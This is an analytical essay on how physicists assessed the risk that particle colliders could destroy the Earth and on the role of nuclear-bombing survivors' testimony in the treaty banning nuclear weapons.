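Everyone has a stake in whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, but few people can follow the safety calculations. In 1999 and 2008, physicists assured the public that new colliders posed no danger. Their physics was almost certainly right, but some of them also treated the small risk that their evidence could not exclude as acceptable, which is a different kind of judgment from a finding in physics.

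### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists first considered an accident of this kind during the Manhattan Project. Some worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released would fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in a Los Alamos report. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a chain reaction, but gave no probability. They added that further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

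Arthur Compton did give a figure, if the writer Pearl Buck reported him correctly. In an interview that Buck published in 1959, Compton said he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, discusses the remark in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the story.

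Compton's remark combines an estimate of the danger, which evidence could support or undermine, with a limit on how much he would tolerate. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A reasonable person might have accepted that risk to get the bomb before Germany did, but refused it once Germany had surrendered.

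### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, started up in 2000. It was built to collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light in a 2.4-mile ring, recreating the hot plasma of particles that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. In 1999, Walter Wagner had written to a magazine to ask whether RHIC might create a black hole. According to Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets*, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that possibility in a published reply but raised another, that the machine might produce strangelets. He called a disaster implausible, but reporters soon began telephoning the laboratory. Its director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the fears.

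Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists have suggested that matter containing many quarks of a third and heavier kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet would be a small lump of this strange matter. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) listed four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to be dangerous, and explained why they thought each unlikely:

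- Strange matter must be stable without outside pressure. Nobody has found any, despite vigorous searches.
- Very small lumps must last long enough to do harm. Theory suggests that surface effects would make them fall apart.
- A collision must be able to make one. RHIC's collisions are far too hot for this to be likely, and a later version of the report compared it to producing an ice cube in a furnace.
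- The lump must have a negative electric charge. Theory strongly favours a positive one, and a positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the surrounding material.

If all four held, a negative strangelet would attract a nearby nucleus, absorb it and grow. It might then keep absorbing nuclei until it had consumed the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius. In the revised report, Busza and colleagues estimated that the machine would need about 10⁴⁶ collisions to make one typical negative strangelet. They expected 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one in that time was about 2 in 10³⁵.

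The committee dealt more quickly with two other fears. The first was that a collision could create a black hole. That requires energy packed into a tiny space, so RHIC's record total energy was irrelevant. The committee pointed out that if total energy were what mattered, a batter hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous. Even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10²². The second fear was that empty space might be unstable, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a different state that would spread at the speed of light. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had shown that natural collisions would have triggered such a change long ago.

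### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

The theory of quarks can't predict everything about strange matter, so the physicists also looked for natural events resembling RHIC's collisions. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have been striking the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for about five billion years. Busza and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei had hit iron in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times at energies they considered relevant. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter by now. With news of the report, Brookhaven National Laboratory published Marburger's simple version of this argument for the public, which was that collisions of comparable energy had been occurring in nature for billions of years with no sign of disaster.

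But a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever they produce flies onward at high speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit the next nucleus. At RHIC two nuclei meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could form almost at rest and survive. Three physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pointed out this loophole. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed it as follows:

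1. Cosmic rays sometimes meet each other head-on in space, as nuclei do at RHIC.
2. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, and some would end up inside new stars.
3. A strangelet would consume its star and release a burst of energy like a supernova.
4. Astronomers see only a few supernovae in each galaxy every thousand years, and would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again.

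From this they calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was less than 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over the planned ten years.

This argument has a loophole too. A strangelet that lasted more than about a ten-millionth of a second, and much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could come to rest and start growing inside RHIC's walls but would decay harmlessly in space. Kent described this and other gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), but noted that they did not affect the theoretical case. When Busza and colleagues revised their report, they called the scenario highly contrived but conceded that on worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

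Later evidence has strengthened the theoretical case a little. Physics Today's *Strangelets do not exist on the Moon* (2009) reported that an analysis of lunar soil found no strangelets.

### A "comfortable margin of error"

In their first version, Busza and colleagues calculated how many dangerous strangelets the Moon should have produced if RHIC were going to produce one. They did not express this evidence as a probability. The number was enormous on their preferred assumptions and about 10,000 and 50,000 on two more cautious sets, which they wrote still left a comfortable margin of error.

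On those numbers, the Moon's survival rules out near-certain disaster but is hardly evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have made 10,000, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If RHIC had only a one-in-10,000 chance of making one, we would expect the Moon to have made one on average, with a 37% chance of having made none. Kent guesses that the committee overlooked this, because he thought no sane person would try to reassure the public with a one-in-10,000 limit on the risk of destroying the Earth.

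Later accounts disagree about this limit. Kent's article originally gave it as one in 5,000, and the law professor Eric Johnson repeated that figure in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). When Johnson later tried to derive it from the committee's report, he got a different answer and wrote to Kent, who found that he had mistakenly doubled the risk. The original count of 10,000 strangelets supports the corrected figure, one in 10,000. Johnson uses this figure in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), but suggests one in 3,679 in a footnote. That seems to be another error, carried over from Kent's correction, because the adjustment Kent describes would give about one in 27,000.

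Dar and colleagues made a plainer mistake when they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years because the risk was no more than 2 in a billion a year. At that upper limit, the chance of disaster over the whole period would be 63%. Johnson compares this to saying that a house on land that floods once a century is safe for a hundred years.

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues refined their calculation and lowered the most cautious of their three limits from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. They also removed the word "comfortable" and said they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable. This was the right correction, because physics could establish the limit but not whether people should be comfortable with it. Unfortunately, the correction had little effect. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the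 first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

### Kent's calculation

Kent's main argument needs only multiplication. About six billion people were alive at the time, so a given chance of killing everyone can be converted into an average number of deaths:

| Published limit on the risk over ten years | Evidence | Average deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
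| 1 in 10,000 | Moon, cautious assumptions, first version | 600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Moon, cautious assumptions, revised version | 60,000 |
| 2 in 1 million | Stars, if the Earth's destruction were very slow | 12,000 |
| 2 in 100 million | Stars, main result | 120 |
| 2 in 100 billion | Moon, preferred assumptions, revised version | 0.12 |

Each published figure is an upper bound on the risk if the assumptions are correct, not an estimate of the likely risk or a prediction that anyone would die. The Moon's survival is consistent with a risk of exactly zero, and Kent says that zero is the true figure if current theory is right. He converts the bounds into expected deaths because some physicists had offered the bounds alone as sufficient reassurance. He argues that we should test that claim by asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. He thought it clear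 that the government would never have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, who wrote the CERN paper with two colleagues, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as a round figure. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse than killing five, so a consistent policy would require a risk about a billion times smaller, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The main bound from the stars, 2 in a billion a year, is two million times higher.

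The result depends on several assumptions:

- The badness of a disaster grows at least in proportion to the number of deaths.
- The policy on radioactive waste is a sensible standard for a physics experiment.
- The benefits of the experiment do not justify a greater risk.
- Future generations count for nothing. Kent thinks they should count, and that including 10¹⁷ future lives would tighten the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

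Adding up the deaths affects the result most. The radiation standard limits the risk to each exposed person, and RHIC passes that test easily, since a risk of 2 in a billion a year is 500 times smaller than one in a million. It fails only if a risk to everyone at once is worse than the same risk to a handful of people. That premise is plausible, but it is a moral judgment.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred a looser standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. The chance of an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity hitting the Earth is perhaps one in a billion a year, so on this view any smaller artificial risk is tolerable. Kent replies that unavoidable dangers do not normally entitle anyone to impose avoidable ones. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He grants that the benefits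 of research might justify a small risk, but says its defenders must then argue for those benefits instead of calling the risk negligible. American regulators also hold others to a strict standard. Johnson notes that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one-in-a-million chance of a single death.

### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, revived the fear of black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for its safety changed:

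- In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions.
- In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed.
- In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether it would happen.
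- In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that the LHC would be safe even without evaporation.

Giddings and Mangano's argument again relied on cosmic rays. In some versions of the theory, black holes would grow too slowly to threaten Earth before the Sun died. In the others, cosmic rays would also make black holes in white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars, but astronomers still see old white dwarfs. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this argument, and Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points.

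Johnson suspects that physicists who replace each failed argument with another have already decided on the answer. That is possible, but scientists also replace weak arguments with better ones when they are working honestly, and the 2008 argument was stronger than the one it replaced. Johnson is on firmer ground when he says that a tiny calculated risk is often much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. The full risk has two parts:

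P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report gives the risk of catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in 100,000 if it were. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in 100 million, ten times the reported figure. Nobody knows the real values, but experts do miss simple things. In 2007 an LHC magnet unit failed violently in a test because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the mistake.

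### Who wrote the safety reports

The first page of the Brookhaven committee's report states that all four members had research support from the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory. The federal judge Richard Posner pointed out that each of them either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for his own theories. Wilczek had also called a disaster implausible in print before he joined. James Sullivan had tried to keep people with that kind of prior commitment off the Cambridge board. Jaffe told a student newspaper that the safety question was absurd, but that Marburger would have damaged the laboratory's reputation by ignoring it. The CERN physicists were independent of Brookhaven, but their own laboratory was planning a similar experiment.

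CERN's later safety group consisted of five physicists from its own theory division, including Mangano. Giddings had already arranged a visiting position at CERN. In 2010 John Ellis, who had worked on one of the reports, said such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. He added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that the argument was valid.

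These reviews were at least public, unlike an earlier one at Berkeley. In the 1970s, physicists there wondered whether an accelerator called the Bevalac might create a dense form of matter that would consume the Earth. A committee met in private and produced a one-page report in 1979, about five years after the first experiments. The nuclear physicist Joseph Kapusta, who describes the episode in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, but the office had no record of one.

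The physicist Francesco Calogero, a former head of the Pugwash conferences, thought the danger from RHIC was tiny but complained that the people discussing it seemed "more concerned with the public relations impact" than with objectivity. He proposed two teams of experts, a blue team to assess the risk objectively and a red team to do its best to show that the experiment was dangerous. Posner wanted a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics, with the power to forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also doubted that RHIC's results would benefit society enough to justify even a slight risk.

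Many physicists would reply that only particle physicists could do the analysis, and that they got it right. Both claims are largely true. Posner, a lawyer, could not have calculated how often cosmic rays collide. When The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard physicists about his book, they rejected his estimate of the danger, and one cited the Moon's survival. But Posner had already explained why head-on collisions might be different, so on that point he showed a closer knowledge of the technical debate than the physicist's short answer did. Kapusta thinks that better communication would calm unreasonable fears and direct attention to more serious threats. It probably would, though the public was told a lot in 1999, and some of it was wrong.

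Calogero's proposal answers the claim about competence better than Posner's, because physicists would sit on both teams. Kent more or less did the red team's job by himself, and found errors that the committee and the CERN physicists had missed. He wasn't completely independent either, since he thanks CERN for financial support. But a red team can only improve the risk estimate. Somebody else would have to decide how much risk to allow, and Kent recommends agreeing on that before anyone proposes a particular experiment. A board like Posner's could set that limit, preferably with members from outside physics.

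### Taking the end of the world to court

Wagner, whose letter had started the Brookhaven controversy, sued unsuccessfully in 1999 and 2000 to stop RHIC. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho filed suit in Hawaii against the US Department of Energy and others to stop the LHC, arguing that the government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. The district court dismissed the case, and Wagner appealed.

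The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal in a short ruling that does not count as precedent. To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show three things:

1. an injury in fact, which requires a credible threat of harm
2. a causal connection between that injury and the conduct complained of
3. a likelihood that a favourable decision would remedy the injury

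Wagner failed all three parts of the test. The judges held that he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. The US government had helped pay for the LHC but did not control it, so the missing statement could not cause "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth". CERN was not a party to the case, so an order against the American government would not have stopped the collider.

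The second and third grounds concern whom Wagner sued, and would not apply to an American collider. The first is harder to avoid. A court that calls a fear speculative has made a rough judgment about its probability without hearing the evidence, and someone who waits until the destruction of the Earth is imminent may sue too late for a court to prevent it. But if the size of a feared disaster were enough on its own, anyone could halt any experiment by alleging a large enough one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave a similar reason when it turned away a complaint about the LHC in 2010.

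Even plaintiffs with standing would face other barriers. The federal government is immune from most lawsuits unless it consents to them, and the law that allows negligence claims offers only compensation afterwards, which is useless if the accident leaves no survivors. CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries. No other agency checks the Department of Energy's experiments. In 1999 a task force at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended outside regulation of the department's nuclear facilities to remove the conflict of interest, but the effort stalled.

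Johnson argues that courts should be able to review such experiments without simply deferring to the agency that runs them. A judge can examine how far to trust the people who say black holes evaporate, even if the judge can't work out whether they do. *The Black Hole Case* proposes looking for four kinds of weakness: defective theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. A judge could find evidence of each in the collider disputes. CERN relied for a time on a kind of radiation that nobody had observed. Dar and colleagues confused a low yearly risk with safety for 500 million years. Brookhaven kept distributing a report that its authors had corrected, and CERN chose its own employees to judge its machine.

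These findings would give a judge good reason to distrust the reports, but would not show that the colliders were dangerous. The theoretical arguments against strangelets remained strong despite the mistakes, and an injunction against the LHC might have delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 without making anyone safer. Johnson's test therefore seems better for deciding whether a laboratory must commission a new, independent review than whether it may run the experiment.

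## Survivors of nuclear weapons and the treaty to ban them

Nuclear weapons have survivors who can describe what the weapons do. The physicists who assessed the risk from colliders had only theory and the evidence of the Moon and stars, because no collider accident has ever harmed the public. Survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings are known in Japanese as hibakusha. The Global Hibakusha Project, which one of its researchers described for TokyoProgressive, extends the word to communities that suffered from weapons tests, weapons factories and reactor accidents. These people ask to be heard because of what they have experienced. For decades, strategists and nuclear-armed governments debated the weapons largely without them.

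### Studied before they were heard

Survivors could describe radiation sickness well before American officials admitted how bad it was. In September 1945 the journalist Wilfred Burchett reported from Hiroshima that people with no visible injuries were dying of an "atomic plague", and American officers publicly denied it. That November General Groves told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die. Koch and Wells recount his testimony in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* and add that officials like him feared public outrage would make the weapons unusable. In occupied Japan, American censors suppressed many accounts of what the bombs had done.

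Scientists, meanwhile, closely studied the survivors' bodies. From 1947 the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, an American research organization, examined thousands of survivors but generally did not treat them, which many resented. The commission and its successor have followed about 94,000 survivors, and their findings underlie much of the world's radiation protection.

Hamasumi Jirō, a survivor interviewed in *Nobel Prize Helps Aging Hibakusha Pass Antinuclear Torch*, says the Japanese government gave the victims no support for years, even after the occupation ended. After the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, a movement against the bomb gathered strength in Japan, and in 1956 survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo, a national confederation of their groups. They wrote in their founding declaration that they hoped to save humanity through the lessons of their experience. They have also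 demanded compensation from the Japanese state, a claim that depends only on what happened to them.

People living near test sites also tried to stop the explosions. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations in April 1954, weeks after the same test, but the United States went on testing there until 1958. Hibakusha reached the UN's main platform in 1982, when Senji Yamaguchi of Nihon Hidankyo addressed a special session on disarmament. Hamasumi quoted that speech at another UN conference in 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Hidankyo Official Calls A-Bombs Devil's Weapons in NPT Speech* (2026).

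### What the strategists could not say

In 1984 the American researcher Carol Cohn attended a summer course taught by nuclear strategists, then spent a year observing them at work. Her article *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes a vocabulary in which dead civilians were "collateral damage" and burning a city was a "countervalue attack". She compared a Japanese writer's description of burned people in Hiroshima with a general's description of a "nuclear environment", which covered only damage to communications. Both could be accurate, but the general described the explosion from the point of view of someone who has to go on fighting, and adding more detail about radio interference would not have brought the victims into his account.

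When Cohn spoke ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. Once she had learned their jargon, they took her seriously, but she found that she could no longer say what she had come to say. The jargon had no term for peace, and the nearest equivalent was "strategic stability", which concerned the balance between arsenals. This is a problem for Collins and Evans's remedy of learning the specialists' language. That remedy worked for the AIDS activists because they and the doctors both wanted to know which treatments worked, whereas Cohn wanted to discuss something the strategists' language had no term for.

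In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker named a related wrong, testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Fricker argues that it can reduce someone from an informant, who tells others things, to a mere source of information, from whom others extract facts. Doctors who measured a survivor's blood and ignored what the survivor said would be an example, and so would an officer who dismissed a patient's account as enemy propaganda because the patient was Japanese. But the charge requires prejudice, and a strategist who thinks a survivor's story has no bearing on whether Moscow would strike first may be right about what the story is evidence for. Cohn's experience is closer to what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, where people are at an unfair disadvantage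 because the concepts they need are missing from the shared stock.

Standpoint theory supports a stronger claim for people like the hibakusha. Feminist philosophers including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it in the 1980s, partly from Marx. They argued that social position affects what people can know, and that the people an institution acts on can see things its managers have little reason to notice. Most defenders say that people have to work for this advantage, usually together, and that it holds only for some questions. Nihon Hidankyo fits this description quite well, since isolated survivors had to find each other before they could recognize a common pattern of illness, poverty and stigma. The theory does not imply that survivors understand the Kremlin better than a specialist on Russia does.

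### From Oslo to New York

The hibakusha's opportunity came when a group of governments began asking what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help them, rather than which arsenals kept the balance stable. The Hiroshima Peace Culture Foundation's *English Newsletter 'PEACE CULTURE' No.95* (2026) lists the conferences they held, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014. Participants in Oslo concluded that no state or international body could cope adequately with the immediate emergency. In Nayarit, hibakusha testified, and the Mexican chair called for a legally binding agreement. In Vienna, people from test areas spoke as well, and Austria pledged to work to fill the legal gap on nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers boycotted the first two meetings, but the United States and Britain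 attended the one in Vienna.

Survivors' testimony helped bring about the treaty, but Toki (2023) gives much of the credit to civil society groups and like-minded governments, which kept pressing the humanitarian argument. The best-known of these groups was the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Setsuko Thurlow, who survived Hiroshima, spoke during the treaty negotiations in March 2017 and accepted ICAN's Nobel Peace Prize that December, as Little recounts.

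On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), which bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its preamble mentions hibakusha twice, first as victims of "unacceptable suffering" and then among those who had worked to eliminate nuclear weapons, alongside the Red Cross, religious leaders and academics. It also recognizes the disproportionate harm to Indigenous peoples. During the talks, The Japan Times (2017) reported on a draft that named Aboriginal Australians and Pacific Islanders, but the final text doesn't name specific Indigenous peoples.

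Article 6 of the treaty requires each member state to provide medical care and psychological support for victims under its jurisdiction, and to provide for their social and economic inclusion. Survivors have no vote in the treaty's decisions, because only states can vote at its meetings, but they can attend as observers through organizations. BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) calls Articles 6 and 7 distinctive because they impose positive obligations, and recommends who should have authority over carrying them out.

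Oddly, these obligations bind Kazakhstan but not Russia. Kazakhstan, which closed the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in 1991 according to The Astana Times' *Disarmament Experts Outline Path to Real Nuclear Justice at Vienna Roundtable*, is a member of the treaty and so must look after the people the Soviet tests harmed. Article 7 requires a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons to help affected members, but Russia hasn't joined.

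The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and had 75 members by its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026), the members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund.

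### The countries that stayed out

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the review conference, as they had the negotiations. In 2017 the United States, Britain and France said they would never join the treaty. They called the ban incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years (JURIST, *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty*, 2017). The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty. Its delegates argued that the treaty conflicted with Dutch duties to NATO, contained unverifiable provisions and might undermine the NPT (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*). Singapore abstained because the treaty left out provisions it wanted.

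Japan's absence is the most awkward. Associated Press' *Japan won’t join UN meeting on nuclear weapons ban* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshimasa Hayashi, called American nuclear deterrence indispensable to protecting Japanese lives and said that even sending an observer would "send a wrong message". Survivors accused the government of making a hollow promise of disarmament while relying on American weapons for protection. In 2026 the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki asked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to send an observer to the review conference, and she cited a very severe security environment (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Mum on Japan Attendance at Nuke Ban Treaty Meeting*). UA.News' *Japan declines observer role at UN nuclear conference* later reported that Japan had refused.

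The hibakusha do not speak for Japan on the treaty. They know what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but 120 million other people would also bear the consequences of a war with China or North Korea, and their elected government has the authority to weigh that danger. However, polls have found that most Japanese people want to join the treaty, which is a better democratic argument against the government's refusal than the survivors' experience.

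### What testimony can establish

In October 2024 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Nihon Hidankyo the Peace Prize, partly for "demonstrating through witness testimony that nuclear weapons must never be used again". That is a lot for testimony to demonstrate, though it is excellent evidence of what the bombs did. Burchett's patients were right about radiation when Groves was wrong, and survivors have described burns, thirst, losing their parents and decades of fear.

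Even here, testimony has limits. Lijon Eknilang was a child on Rongelap, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, when fallout came down there in 1954. In 1995 she told the International Court of Justice about her seven miscarriages and about other women's severely deformed babies. Listeners had every reason to believe that these things happened. But to learn how many of the miscarriages and deformities radiation caused, researchers would need to compare the islanders with similar women who were not exposed, and even an honest witness can't supply that comparison.

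The nuclear powers also dispute how much the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki shows about other uses of nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of Britain and the United States, accepted that a nuclear war would devastate humanity but rejected the implication that any use of a nuclear weapon would. The three governments have a point, since a small weapon fired at a warship in mid-ocean might kill only its crew. The hibakusha can reply that two bombs, small by today's standards, killed roughly 210,000 people. The bombings cannot show whether a single strike at sea would escalate into further nuclear strikes, because Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

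The main disagreement is over deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Its defenders can accept everything the survivors say, since deterrence relies on fear of that horror. They point out that no two great powers have fought an all-out war since 1945. That record is consistent with successful deterrence, but also with luck, trade or exhaustion after two world wars, and no one can compare it with a history without the bomb. Strategists also have no practical experience of nuclear war. In the 1960s the young Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven reportedly told a general who was pulling rank, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

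At the review conference Thurlow, now 94, called deterrence "utter insanity, illusion and delusion" and said that nuclear states were keeping the world hostage (Jiji Press' *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition*). Calling deterrence an illusion is a claim about whether it works, and surviving Hiroshima gives her no special evidence on that question. Her hostage complaint is that nuclear states impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. That objection would stand even if deterrence worked most of the time, and like the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, it appeals to a stake that everyone shares. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *The Key to a World without Nuclear Weapons* reports a more conventional argument from ICAN's Beatrice Fihn, that possessing the weapons for deterrence pushes others, such as North Korea, to acquire them, and that a growing number of conflicts could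 then turn nuclear.

The two kinds of evidence do meet at one point, which some invented numbers can show. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the chance of a great-power war is 1% a year, and that such a war would kill 50 million people. Suppose that deterrence cuts the chance to 0.2%, but that a nuclear war would kill five billion:

- Without nuclear weapons: 0.01 × 50 million = 500,000 expected deaths a year
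- With deterrence: 0.002 × 5 billion = 10 million expected deaths a year

On these figures, deterrence prevents four wars out of five and is still the worse policy. To break even, it would have to make war a hundred times less likely. A defender of deterrence can object that disarmed states might rebuild their weapons during a war, which would raise the first figure, perhaps by a lot. But the worse a nuclear war would be, the better deterrence has to work to be worth having, so anyone who underestimates the suffering will overrate the policy. The survivors' evidence therefore matters to the strategists' own calculation.

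Survivors' testimony is less helpful on the question of extinction. Within a day or so of the bombing, rescuers and doctors were reaching Hiroshima from towns that still had food, trains and hospitals. A large nuclear war might leave no such towns, and most of its victims might starve under skies darkened by smoke, thousands of kilometres from any explosion. Nobody has lived through that, so estimates have to come from models. The preamble to the ban treaty nonetheless says that nuclear weapons have grave implications for human survival. That may well be true, but it goes beyond what survivors could have witnessed.

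### Whether testimony changes minds

The historian Robert Jacobs told The Independent that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki have long believed that if the world heard the hibakusha's stories, everyone would turn against nuclear weapons. Nobody seems to have published a randomized test of this belief. The closest evidence comes from surveys taken after survivors' talks and from experiments with written information.

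Takashi (2018), in *How have A-bomb survivors' testimonies influenced American high school students?*, analysed answers from 1,014 students who had heard hibakusha speak. After a 2015 talk in New York, 13 of 49 students said their views had changed significantly and 16 said slightly. After a 2014 talk, 9 of 58 reported a large change and 29 a small one. Many explained that they had not known what the bomb did. The study had no comparison group, and the students judged their own change of mind, often presumably in front of their teachers. A student can also learn what a bomb does without changing their position on deterrence.

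Koch and Wells ran an experiment with the polling firm YouGov in which Americans chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a country trying to develop nuclear weapons. Of those who read nothing about the aftermath, 22% chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14% of those who read what each kind of attack would do to civilians. In the first group, 67% said they would approve if the president chose the nuclear strike, compared with 35% in the second. Some respondents had preferred nuclear weapons because they thought they killed painlessly, the same error that Groves had encouraged. These large effects came from reading facts about suffering, with no survivor present.

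Other results are less encouraging. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tested messages about the legality of nuclear use, its military value and the precedent it would set, and then exposed people to counterarguments, as happens in real debates. Most messages had modest effects that faded after people heard the counterarguments. The most effective message appealed to self-interest by arguing that if America used nuclear weapons, its enemies would be more likely to use them later. Faber (2026), in *Findings From An Educational Survey About Nuclear Disarmament*, gave humanitarian and historical information to a random subset of 172 respondents. Their opinions barely differed from those of the other respondents, though a sample that small could detect only a large effect.

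Koch and Wells corrected a specific mistake about how people die, which may be why their information worked better than most. If so, survivors' testimony should most influence people who don't yet know what the weapons do, and have little effect on a defence minister who knows and supports deterrence anyway.

### A panel of scientists

The UN General Assembly created the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War on 24 December 2024, by 136 votes to 3 with 29 abstentions (*Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). The panel is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later and at scales from regional to global. It can review existing studies and commission new ones. The Assembly did not ask it to assess whether deterrence works or how likely a nuclear war is.

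Russia, France and Britain voted in committee against a UN panel to study the effects of nuclear war, while China voted in favour and the United States abstained (Diaz-Maurin, 2024, *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*). Britain's ambassador, Riley, said in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that the world had long known the facts, that a panel could not produce "new" evidence, and that money was short. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will concluded in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* that the opponents wanted to keep the facts from the public.

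That accusation goes beyond the evidence, since a government may sincerely think a study is a waste of money. But Riley's argument is weak too. Everybody knows that a nuclear war would be horrific, but the dispute over soot is unresolved, so it is still unclear whether famine would kill billions of people far from the fighting.

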